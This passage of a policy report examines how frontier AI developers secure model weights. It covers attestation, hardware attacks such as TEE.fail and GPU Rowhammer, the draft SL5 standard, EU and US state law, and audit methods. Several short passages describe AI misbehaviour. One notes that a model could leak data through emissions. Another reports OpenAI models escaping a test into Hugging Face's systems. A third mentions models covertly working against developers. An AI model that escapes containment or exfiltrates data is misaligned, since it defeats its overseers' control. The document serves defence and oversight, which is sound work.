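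### One attestation, from chip to verifier

Suppose a developer wants to load its weights onto a rented server. The server starts an isolated virtual machine, and the Intel processor computes a hash of the software it loads. The processor signs this hash, and a chain of certificates links the signing key to Intel. The GPU produces its own signed report, with a signing key linked to NVIDIA in the same way.

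The developer's verifier, a program running elsewhere, receives the reports and checks their signatures. It also checks that the firmware (the low-level software built into the chips) is up to date and that the measurement matches the hash of the software the developer approved. Each signed report should include a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old one. If the checks pass, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted links, and the developer's key server can send the key to the weights.

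The cloud company's system administrators no longer have to be honest for this to work, but the developer still relies on many other people.

| Who the developer has to trust | What for | Evidence they hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor maker, such as Intel or AMD | Sound design, safe firmware, secret signing keys | Design reviews, reports of flaws, key records |
| Accelerator maker, such as NVIDIA | The same for the accelerator | The same for the accelerator |
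| Chip factories, and whoever installs the chips' identity keys | Chips that match the design | Production and key-installation records |
| Server makers and shippers | Machines with no altered or added parts | Parts lists and delivery records |
| Data-centre operator | Keeping attackers away from the hardware | Door logs, video and repair records |
| Whoever runs the verifier | Honest checks against the right list | The verifier's code and logs |
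| The developer's own staff | Approving safe software and guarding the key server | Code reviews, approvals and key requests |

If each of these seven suppliers had a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a serious failure for a year, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all seven would avoid one would be 0.99⁷, or about 93 per cent. The real figures are unknown, but adding another supplier can only lower the overall chance.

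### Attacks on the hardware's guarantees

In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on servers that use DDR5, the current generation of main memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report spending less than $1,000 on a device that sits between the memory and the processor and observes the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker must be able to open the server and control its operating system.

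On a fully updated Intel machine, the researchers extracted a key that certifies the machine's attestations. They could then sign convincing reports for software running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. On a recent AMD processor, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

The weakness arises because these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), an older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that this variation was dropped to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much.

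Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in existing processors. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that the product isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix.

That position is reasonable if someone trustworthy guards the building. Several of the researchers' examples came from blockchain networks, where the person operating the machine may be the attacker. A frontier developer can be much stricter and release keys only to specific processors that it knows are in secure buildings, a defence that Chuang and colleagues discuss. This would stop a forged report from an unknown machine, but not a technician who tampers with an approved one.

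Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed behind their attestation keys. As the title suggests, a machine could then appear up to date without being secure. The seed is stored in fuses inside the chip, so an update probably couldn't replace a stolen one. The developer would have to stop trusting Milan processors, and would need an inventory of its chips by model to know how many machines to withdraw.

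Accessing one row of GPU memory cells very rapidly can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in the rows beside it, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also offer. The attacker needed to run a program on the victim's GPU but didn't need physical access. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack could degrade an AI model that had been 80 per cent accurate. NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits to repair small memory errors.

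GPUHammer damaged a model without stealing it, but later researchers used the same effect to take control of a whole system, which could let an attacker steal data. *GPUThor* (2026) then showed that error correction isn't a secure defence. It produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. Common forms of error correction can repair one wrong bit in a small group and detect two, but three may go undetected. If the flips were rare and random, a 23,500-fold increase would make three in the same group about 13 trillion times as likely.

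NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a research computing consortium. The notice says error correction stopped two of the earlier attacks, so it is still worth turning on.

This work concerns GDDR memory. The largest AI clusters mostly use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory instead, so the results may not apply to them. An examiner can still check whether outsiders ever share a GPU with a valuable model, and whether staff investigate a sudden rise in corrected memory errors.

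### Firmware, management controllers and parts

An attacker who replaces a chip's firmware may be able to turn off its memory isolation or falsify its measurements. An accelerator should therefore refuse firmware that its maker hasn't signed. It should also refuse old versions with known flaws, since those have valid signatures too.

A server also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main system is off. Someone who takes over the controller may keep access after staff have wiped the server's disks, and attestation of the main processor may not cover the controller's firmware. The controllers' network should be separate from the ordinary office network. An examiner can choose a few servers at random, have staff read the firmware from every component, and compare its hashes with the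 manufacturers'.

Altered parts can also arrive with a new server or be installed during a repair. The operator should be able to match every replaced part with a repair request, a delivery record and the names of the people who entered the room. After an unexplained shutdown, the operator should physically inspect the server before giving it any keys again, because someone may have opened it while it was off.

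### Rented clusters and divided evidence

A developer that rents its computers may never see most of these records. The cloud company has the door logs, but it may rent the building from another firm and buy servers from a third. Each firm can truthfully report that its own part is in order while nobody notices a gap between them. For example, the cloud company might assume that the building's owner searches visiting technicians, while the owner assumes that the cloud company escorts them.

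A paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, lists what a cloud provider must guarantee for confidential use of a model, including isolated processors and memory, attestation of the running software, and limits on access by the provider's own operators. The paper also describes two ways to include accelerators. The developer can use accelerators with built-in support for confidential computing, or extend protection from the main processor to accelerators that lack it. The second approach gives an examiner another connection to check.

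Using several clouds multiplies this work. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, notes that Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, which all have different security designs. When the post appeared, TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues add that the industry has no common standard for verifying attestations across different chips. An auditor who gets a good result on one cloud therefore learns little about the same model on another.

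Even an examiner with access to everything would find some records missing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the fast networks connecting accelerators have no points for inspecting traffic or enforcing rules. It says operators and AI companies must either treat AI data centres like ordinary ones or improvise their own controls.

The contract between the developer and the cloud company should let the examiner question both, and preferably their main suppliers. The examiner could then follow one server through all their records, from delivery and installation to its latest repair and key request. If the companies disagree about where that server was on a given day, the examiner has found a problem that their separate audits would have missed.

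### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for SL5, RAND's top security level. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 with about 100 technical contributors from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

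The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds settings or guidance. For example, NIST's catalogue calls for double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from the secure area. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, covers 43 controls in 10 families. A developer that met all 43 would still fall short of SL5, because the draft includes only measures that take a long time to prepare.

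The design is meant to resist attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years to work and up to $1 billion. The developer would put its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights would sit in smaller "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave would be in a single building, run only tested and signed software, and have a hardware limit on outgoing data.

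The main intended user is a developer that has nearly automated its own AI research and gains more from using a model internally than from selling it. This matters because a model on a completely isolated network can't serve the public over the internet. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could serve models at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about sites built only to run finished models. It proposes strict separation between parts of the system, mathematical checks of its design, and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND says proven technology is enough to build such sites today and recommends them for national security and emergency response, a much narrower job than training models and serving millions of customers.

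The SL5 Standard uses NIST's catalogue but has no official status. NIST is developing its own overlays for AI. In July 2026 it also published a separate draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, with basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, links this draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

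The SL5 draft bases its building rules on those for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence, but it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a site meets them. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. A company could hardly expect a regulator to accept it without an outside check.

### Three controls that need years of preparation

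The first example concerns buying accelerators (control SA-4). Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that it can block the host server's access even if an attacker has taken over the server. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, this isolation depends partly on the main processor. The circuits have to be in the design before tapeout, when the maker sends the finished design to the factory, because a customer can later update the firmware but can't add missing circuits. TEE.fail shows the consequences of discovering a hardware weakness too late.

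Shielding against stray signals (PE-19(1)) has to be part of the building from the start, because adding it later could mean emptying a working data centre and rebuilding much of it. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and its power use varies with the work it is doing. Both can reveal information. The draft calls for shielding and separate power conditioning around the whole secure area, with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling. Pipes, cables and air ducts must pass through without letting signals out.

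The draft also requires systems that hold the most sensitive models to sit in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues mention that an advanced model could send messages out by varying its machine's emissions.

Protection against tampering (SR-9 and its extension, SR-9(1)) has to cover a chip's design, manufacture and delivery. Someone who altered the chip at the factory could install a hidden way around every other defence. The buyer can't supervise the chip's production once it has arrived.

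Inspecting chips helps only a little. Suppose 100 chips in a delivery of 100,000 have a hidden change, and inspectors examine 300 at random with a method that always detects it. They would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding an altered chip. If an attacker had changed only one chip, the chance would be 0.3 per cent.

An examiner can check a developer's preparations for SL5 now, even though nobody can inspect a finished SL5 site yet. A developer that says it is preparing should be able to produce chip contracts that specify the required features, building plans that include shielding, and an agreement that gives it access to the manufacturer's production records.

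### A module that never releases the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical answer, a "secure weight module" that stores the weights and runs the model inside the same tamper-resistant device. Its very simple interface would accept requests and return answers, but would have no command for copying the weights. Even the developer's administrators could not read them.

Banks already keep encryption keys in sealed devices that work in a similar way. But a key is tiny, while a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up a terabyte. If each accelerator had 200 gigabytes of memory, the module would need at least five just to hold the weights, and more to serve customers quickly. It would therefore be a sealed server, or perhaps a sealed rack, with the cooling and power that requires.

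The module is still a proposal. Its designers would have to decide how to repair a failed chip without opening the sealed part, and how to load a new model without creating a way to take one out. If the module erased its weights when it detected tampering, a false alarm could interrupt the service, and the developer would need a protected backup, which thieves would then target. Customers could also still use the model's answers for distillation.

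The module would also hamper researchers, who need more operations than its simple interface allows. Thiergart and colleagues raise a related concern that an attacker might combine several permitted operations on today's accelerators to get data out. Two possible defences are to have firmware check that operations run in an approved order and to merge operations into larger ones that have been tested for leaks. It is still unclear whether either would work for ordinary training and research.

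### Research speed and the case for starting now

Isolation makes everyday research slower. The draft bans interactive programming inside Weight Enclaves, so a researcher who now changes a few lines of code and runs them immediately would have to wait for testing and a signature. If each wait took a day, ten successive small corrections would take ten working days. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights could still move quickly in confined parts of the wider isolated network.

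Training across several sites would be disrupted more. Weight Enclaves in different buildings can't connect by network, and anything above the limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted disks. A full update to a trillion weights at 16 bits each is 2 terabytes, and in ordinary training the chips exchange updates every few seconds or minutes. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one delivery of disks a day, but they call this speculative and accept that the rule might prevent distributed training altogether.

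Thiergart herself said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also thought that government clearances were too slow and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. The 2026 draft tries to address some of these concerns by allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco to connect to distant data centres through two encryption devices from different suppliers. But it asks whether even these links could withstand an attack by a leading state.

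SL5 would slow a developer's work, but the task force says a developer can prepare now and accept the slowdown only if it decides to activate SL5. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, AI research will probably become automated before SL5 is ready. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues for a national effort to reach SL5 sooner.

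The case for starting early is strongest for chips. If new security features take three years to go from specification to installed machines, a developer that begins in January 2027 won't have them until 2030, after the target date. The features would also be useful without SL5, because companies and governments with sensitive data increasingly ask for confidential computing.

Shielded buildings are a riskier investment because they would do little for ordinary customers and a developer that builds now might build the wrong thing. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much shielding the racks need or whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A developer could limit the risk by shielding one new building and measuring how much the restrictions slow its researchers before it commits to more.

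## What the law lets a regulator ask for

A developer can refuse to show an examiner its key logs, vendor contracts or building plans unless a law or a contract requires it to. The European Union has the most developed law of this kind. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower ones, and the US federal government relies mainly on a voluntary accord. These laws and the accord differ in which assets they cover, how good the security has to be, what officials can demand and what a company risks if it doesn't comply.

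### "Adequate" security in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, mentions protecting weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. A regulator could cite that recital to argue that Article 55 also covers code and training data, although the article doesn't name either.

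The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the measures a company can adopt to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to the news site Arab48. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that hasn't signed has to show compliance another way.

Each signatory writes its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and must take account of the models' current and expected capabilities. The Code doesn't set a RAND level, and mentions RAND's report on weights only as an example of guidance a company can compare its measures with. One signatory could therefore aim for roughly SL3 and another, with an equally capable model, for SL4,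 and both could claim to follow the Code.

If the Code covers state attackers at all, it does so under "other expected threat actors". A regulator could reasonably insist on including them, since Anthropic itself says that state-backed threats call for more investment. Insiders are a harder case because the Code lists them without qualification, while Anthropic's threat model leaves out sophisticated insiders. It is unclear whether the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, would accept that exclusion.

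The Code also lists specific controls. Several would produce the records an examiner wants, but the developer can decide whether it needs some of the others.

| What signatories promise | What an examiner could check | What the developer decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A registry of every device and location that stores weights | Whether a fresh search finds copies missing from it | Very little |
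| A review, at least every six months, of who and what may access weights | The date and result of each review | How many people and programs keep access |
| Confidential computing "as appropriate" | Which machines use it | Whether to use it |
| Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output | The configured limits | The rate, and whether to limit output or use another method |
| Checks of training data for signs of tampering | Whether the checks took place | How thorough they are |
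| Outside security reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate | The reviewers' reports | Whether its own expertise is inadequate |

A company may replace any of these controls with an alternative that serves the same purpose if it justifies the change to the AI Office. It may also skip the security commitment for any model less capable than one the public can already download, which makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead. The Code has no separate controls for know-how, so only general measures such as access management and software updates protect algorithmic insights.

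Signatories describe their security in a "Model Report", which the AI Office should normally receive by the time a model goes on the market. They may leave out only what national security law requires them to omit. A company usually has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

The AI Office should therefore learn more than the public does, but perhaps not everything it needs. Signatories must describe the limitations of their safety measures, such as filters on a model's answers. For security measures, they must list the measures and explain how these meet the Security Goal, but they are not explicitly required to describe limitations. A Model Report might therefore omit the caveats that Anthropic redacted from its August Risk Report unless the AI Office asked for them.

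### From written questions to access

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

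Article 92 could give an examiner much more direct access to the evidence. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* and MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* both describe a draft regulation under which the Commission could request access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model. An examiner with access to the hosting infrastructure could read the configured limit on outgoing data instead of relying on a description of it.

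These powers are for evaluating a model, but much of the evidence about security is in door logs, staff files and vendor contracts. For certain AI systems under the AI Office's sole supervision, Mondaq describes separate powers to interview people and inspect premises, but it mentions no such powers for the models themselves. The AI Office may have to rely on written requests or a developer's cooperation to examine the developer's building or staff controls.

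Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to obstructing an evaluation, so a provider could be fined as much for refusing access as for having poor security.

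### The first requests, in August 2026

Enforcement began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and the first requests followed within weeks, most likely on 24 August. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Mätzler's firm represents AI providers and probably saw some of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right for the first letters because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices") reported the requests on 26 August.

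One set of questions concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv she wanted to be sure that developers protected their models and physical infrastructure. In particular, she wanted to know how they would prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. A second set, on copyright and summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies.

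It is unclear how many companies received the security questions. Arab48 links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security measures, but Euractiv and Mondaq link it to copyright. The Commission didn't send requests to every provider, and Virkkunen said this was because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Whether a provider received a request is therefore not a sign of how good its security is.

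Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents and that the AI Office, the first regulator with the power to demand more, had found them insufficient.

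Accounts differ on whether companies had to answer the letters, which Mätzler says were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says nobody has to answer a simple request about AI systems that only the AI Office supervises, though a false answer can bring a fine. For models, it describes fines for ignoring a request. Euractiv says companies must answer, but could be fined for not replying only after a second request. The difference may matter little in practice, because the Commission can follow up a letter that gets no reply.

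Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. The Commission has not published them. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* ("EU demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic") noted that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. The Commission also had not announced that either company's security was adequate.

### Models that never reach the market

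In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said, in an account quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. A model like this may be more capable than any on sale, and so more attractive to a thief. Whether the EU's security duty applies to such a model is in dispute.

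The narrow reading starts with the Act's definitions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) ("When 'unreleased AI models' enter the law's field of view") explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, that is, makes it available in the EU for the first time. A company that never offers its research model to anyone would therefore have no Article 55 duty for it. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before release. Hardwareluxx notes that this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape isn't obviously a test of that kind.

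*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four arguments for the broad reading based on Article 2(1), which defines whom the Act covers, and tests them against the research exemptions. Article 2(1) includes some companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. A recital also supports the broad reading. Under it, a provider has no duties for its own model if it uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that a model used for essential internal work could be covered. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so if an unreleased model took over that work, the company would struggle to argue that the work was inessential.

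The Commission seems to take a position between the two. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI") quotes an official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This may be enough to investigate an escape, but it is a poor basis for preventing theft, because the security duty would begin only after security had failed and an examiner would have no right to check the safeguards beforehand.

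Developers that signed the Code have promised more than this. They accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. This commitment covers a model that a company is preparing for sale, but it doesn't clearly cover one the company never intends to sell. Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 Standard for a developer that keeps its best model for its own research, so the commitment might not cover that model.

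The narrow reading is closer to the wording of the definitions, but the broad one better serves the purpose of a rule against theft, since stolen weights are just as dangerous whether or not the model was on sale. Punto Informatico says the dispute could lead to the first legal battles over the Act.

### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers internal use more directly. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their staff use. The framework must cover how the company stops insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so each company has to meet only the standard it sets for itself.

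*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the reasoning behind this. Because companies know most about the technology, the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. But public bodies have few ways to check claims about security. Officials receive reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use, but SB 53 requires no independent audit, and companies may redact their published documents to protect their cybersecurity.

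SB 53 treats unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies an unreleased model and the developer finds out the next day. The developer does not have to report the theft, because nobody has been hurt. If someone later used the copy to kill people, the developer would have to report the theft, but by then it would be too late for the state to warn other developers about the method of attack.

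The EU's Code is stricter on this point. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one is hurt, and this includes breaches in which weights leave the company. The Carnegie report also lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California still needs.

A breach of SB 53 can cost a company up to $1 million. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, write that the law leaves unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 per cent, and it would take 600 such fines to match the EU's 3 per cent. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit may deter such a company more than the fine.

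New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's model, with some additions. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have counted theft of weights as an incident if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

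Illinois goes further than California on security. The governor signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, large frontier developers must protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. California's law mainly requires a company to describe its safeguards and then follow them. According to Huxiu, the Illinois law expressly covers development as well as deployment.

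SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028, so developers will have the duty for a year before an outsider has to check whether they meet it. The audits could give a state regulator something California's law does not, if the auditors can see confidential records and the regulator can read their findings. SB 315's mention of tampering is also useful, because RAND's levels for weights cover only theft. But a developer could argue that poisoning training data isn't tampering with weights, because it corrupts the model without anyone touching the stored file.

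### The federal accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor might produce the evidence an examiner wants, but the accord is voluntary, so a regulator can't use it to demand the auditor's report. A company can also withdraw from the accord without breaking the law.

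Federal officials have also acted outside the accord. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI developers, an inquiry that had begun before the signing. The commission can compel companies to produce documents and can act against deceptive claims, which might include public statements that overstate a developer's security. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but the appointment doesn't itself oblige developers to open their records.

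### What published frameworks commit companies to

Both the EU's Code and California's law depend heavily on documents that developers write about themselves. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall isn't due to missing technology.

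SaferAI calls security against theft "containment". It wants each framework to set a threshold for dangerous ability and a measurable level of containment that a model must have once it reaches that threshold. An examiner could then test both. In the assessment, the median score for setting risk limits and thresholds was 17 per cent, and a combination of the best practices would reach only 39 per cent. The median score for the safeguards themselves, including containment, was 21 per cent.

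These grades measure companies' written commitments, so a developer with excellent security would score badly if its framework were vague, and a precise framework would score well even if the developer ignored it. The scoring also involves judgement, and the companies may have revised their documents since 2025. But regulators who have to enforce a framework start from the same text, so its gaps matter even where the developer's security is good.

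An examiner could quickly confirm that Anthropic limits outgoing data. But without a published rate, or a target for how likely the company should be to catch a thief, the examiner can't tell whether those limits meet Anthropic's commitment.

### Should the rules be more specific?

Broad wording can keep a law from going out of date. Suppose a law had set 1 megabit a second as a safe limit in 2024. If thieves then learned to compress weights 16-fold, they could steal them in a sixteenth of the time, and a company could still comply with much less protection. A law that required a particular kind of confidential computing might have the same problem after an attack like TEE.fail. Publishing the details can also help attackers, since a thief who knows the exact limit can stay just below it.

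Broad wording also causes problems, especially when a company writes its own standard. Under SB 53, a developer that promises to keep outgoing data below a stated rate can be fined for exceeding it, but it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" limits. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even around major decisions such as pausing development. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

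The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding details from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them secure. Developers can still give a number when threats change, as long as they revise it regularly. A developer could publicly commit in its framework to withstanding a named class of attacker on RAND's scale, with at most a 10 per cent chance of a successful theft over a year. It could give the AI Office, in confidence, the rate limit, the size of the smallest usable copy and the measured chance of detection, and update all three with its six-monthly Model Report. An examiner could then redo the calculation and tell the developer whether it had met its commitment.

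## How a security claim is tested, and what each test proves

Suppose a developer tells a regulator, "Our weights are protected at SL3." On RAND's scale, that should stop organised criminals and disgruntled employees. The law lets the regulator ask for evidence, and an examiner has to find out whether the claim is true.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify each specific claim a developer makes. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and had in mind models that covertly work against their developers, but the method should work at least as well for theft, since RAND has already listed what SL3 requires.

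The examiner has no agreed procedure to follow. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies as their seventh most important priority. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it. A sensible examination would define the scope of the claim, read the documents, interview staff, inspect live settings and logs, attempt a break-in, and then watch for changes.

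### Deciding what "our weights" means

In a security claim, "our weights" could mean the best-known model on the company's own servers, or every checkpoint, customer version and research model in every cloud. A developer could honestly mean either, so a true statement about the first could leave a regulator wrongly believing that it covers the second.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at more than 20 organisations, uses the term "portfolio blindness" for cases where an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and treats it as typical. It also describes a mismatch of boundaries, where a company guards its public interface well and its weight storage badly. An auditor who tested only the interface would report good security, which would be true of the interface but not of the weight storage.

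The places an examination leaves out can carry more risk than the ones it covers. Suppose a developer keeps weights in 40 places. In 38 of them the chance of theft is 0.5 per cent a year each, and in the other two, a pair of old research clusters, it is 10 per cent each. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 17 per cent for the 38 places and about 33 per cent for all 40, so an examination that skipped the two clusters would miss roughly half the risk.

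The examiner should write down which models, copies, sites and stages of development the claim covers, and on what date. They should also list any SL3 measures the developer has replaced, and state what result would count against the claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend settling such criteria before the work begins, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the findings. The examiner can detect a narrow scope by comparing it with the inventory of weights and with records of computing hardware. A cluster that is using power but appears in neither needs an explanation.

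### Reading the documents

A policy that requires two people to approve access to weights proves only that the policy exists. Records that staff made for some other purpose are better evidence, because they weren't written to impress an examiner. A dated repair request, an invoice for security keys or an argument recorded in meeting minutes shows that somebody did something.

A carefully worded claim can mislead. "All staff access requires approval" may be true while 60 automated accounts read the weights without it. "We use hardware-enforced limits" may be true of only one data centre out of nine. The examiner can ask for the list of exceptions and older versions of the policy, and compare the company's public statements with what it tells its own engineers.

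A review based only on documents can test whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is right. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) acknowledged this limit in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and could draw only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though METR says the company redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed.

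### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

A developer will probably offer the examiner two familiar documents. The first is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

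In a SOC 2 audit, the company writes the description of its system and chooses the controls meant to satisfy the criteria. The auditor then tests samples, for example by picking 25 people who left the company and checking that each lost access on time. This is useful evidence, and a good report lists the cases where a control failed. But SOC 2 is mainly for customers who want to know how a supplier handles their data, so the description may cover the paid service and leave out the research clusters that hold the newest weights.

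The second document is a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. To earn it, an organisation decides which parts of itself the certificate will cover, assesses its own risks and chooses how to treat them. It must also review the standard's 93 reference controls and justify any it leaves out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The certificate shows that the organisation has a working process for finding and managing risks, not that the remaining risks are small. A company could conclude that stopping a foreign intelligence service would cost too much, formally accept that risk and still get its certificate.

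Neither scheme specifies an attacker the company must be able to resist, and neither requires the auditor to try to steal anything. A developer at SL1 and one at SL4 could hold the same two documents. Those documents can't establish that a developer could resist a state, and they only partly support a claim that it could resist criminals and insiders.

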